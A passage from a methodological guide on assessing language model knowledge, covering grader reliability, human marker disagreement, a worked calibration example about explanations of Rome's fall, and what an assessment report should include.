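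After the models had seen five marked examples, the error of their combined marks on the essays fell to 3.2 points out of 100. This made the marks look accurate, but they still did not put the essays in the same order as the human marks did. The models had learned which marks were typical but not which essays deserved them, partly because the human markers barely agreed on an order and most of their marks were close together. Judging whether a reply meets a stated condition should be easier than ranking essays, but an assessor should check sensitivity and specificity as well as the average mark.

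Adding more graders may not help. Corsi and colleagues found that all three models marked the weakest assignments too generously and the strongest too harshly, so averaging their marks did not remove the error. No model or prompt was best at all three universities.

Agreement among graders can also hide a real dispute. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules were clear, people and models agreed closely. But the rules did not cover answers that reached the correct conclusion and omitted a decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. None of the 26 models consistently marked like the third examiner, although all three examiners had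 followed the rules.

Clearer questions may reduce such disputes but are unlikely to remove most of them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that doctors judging medical answers disagreed in 22.5% of cases, mostly over borderline answers. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. But these features explained only about 3% of the variation.

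For Rome, the assessor asks a second historian to mark the calibration replies. The first historian passed explanations that mentioned the east only briefly, but the second requires a reason why the cause was weaker there. The grader's sensitivity against the second historian's marks is still 0.95, but its specificity is only 0.70. The corrected rate is therefore (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or about 0.62, instead of 0.69.

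The verdict on Rome is undecided because the interval includes the threshold and the historians disagree about what the third condition requires. Collecting more replies could solve only the first problem. To solve the second, the assessor has to decide how much a reply must include about the east and then have the replies marked again.

### Reading the pattern of replies

The same pattern of replies can have several explanations, and further checks can separate them:

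| Pattern | Possible readings | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Steady and right | The model knows the answer, repeats a memorized sentence, or has a habit that happens to give the right answer | Ask further questions, including some whose correct answer is "no" |
| Steady and wrong | It has learned a false answer, misreads the question, or is right where the reference is wrong or out of date | Check the reference, then use other wordings |
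| Varied and right | It knows several correct answers, or guesses where most guesses would be right | Ask whether plausible false answers are also correct |
| Varied and wrong | It is guessing, or its replies answer different interpretations of the question | Specify the question fully and sample again |
| Abstains | It lacks the answer, or the prompt, its training or a safety rule makes it decline | Remove any option to abstain, ask for a best guess, and compare the result with chance |
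| Answers only when pressed | It has the answer but does not offer it, or pressure makes it guess | Ask about each answer in a new conversation, mixed with false ones |

A model may fit more than one row, as this one did on the blood-pressure question.

### What a report has to state

For someone else to repeat an assessment, the report has to include:

- The question, the asker's goal, the reading, the conditions for an answer, and the date of the evidence behind them.
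- The definition of ignorance, the threshold, and the planned number of replies, with a note of anything that changed after sampling began.
- The model's exact version, the dates of the test, the temperature, the instructions, the available tools, and whether the model could reason before answering.
- Every wording in full, with the number of replies and the rate for each.
- All the replies and their marks, including refusals, best guesses and answers to further questions.
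- Who or what marked the replies, the marking instructions, and how far the human markers agreed.
- For a model grader, its version and prompt, the calibration counts, and both the raw and corrected rates.
- The interval, and whether it covers variation in replies, wordings, calibration, or all three.

Fiedler recommends giving similar details about graders. If the grader proves unreliable, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable estimate.

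A short verdict on Rome might read:

> The verdict is undecided. A model grader passed 140 of 200 replies to 20 listed wordings of the question. Correcting for the grader's errors gives a pass rate of 0.69 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.81) using one historian's marks and 0.62 using another's. The threshold was 0.6, which falls within the interval. The interval applies only to the 20 listed wordings.

Another assessor who repeats the test may get different replies. A study that Messing cites found that, even at temperature 0, differences in computing infrastructure produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points. If the second assessor finds 12 of 20 explanations of Rome's fall acceptable, instead of 14, sampling alone could easily account for the difference. Publishing the replies lets others check the marking even after the company has withdrawn the model.
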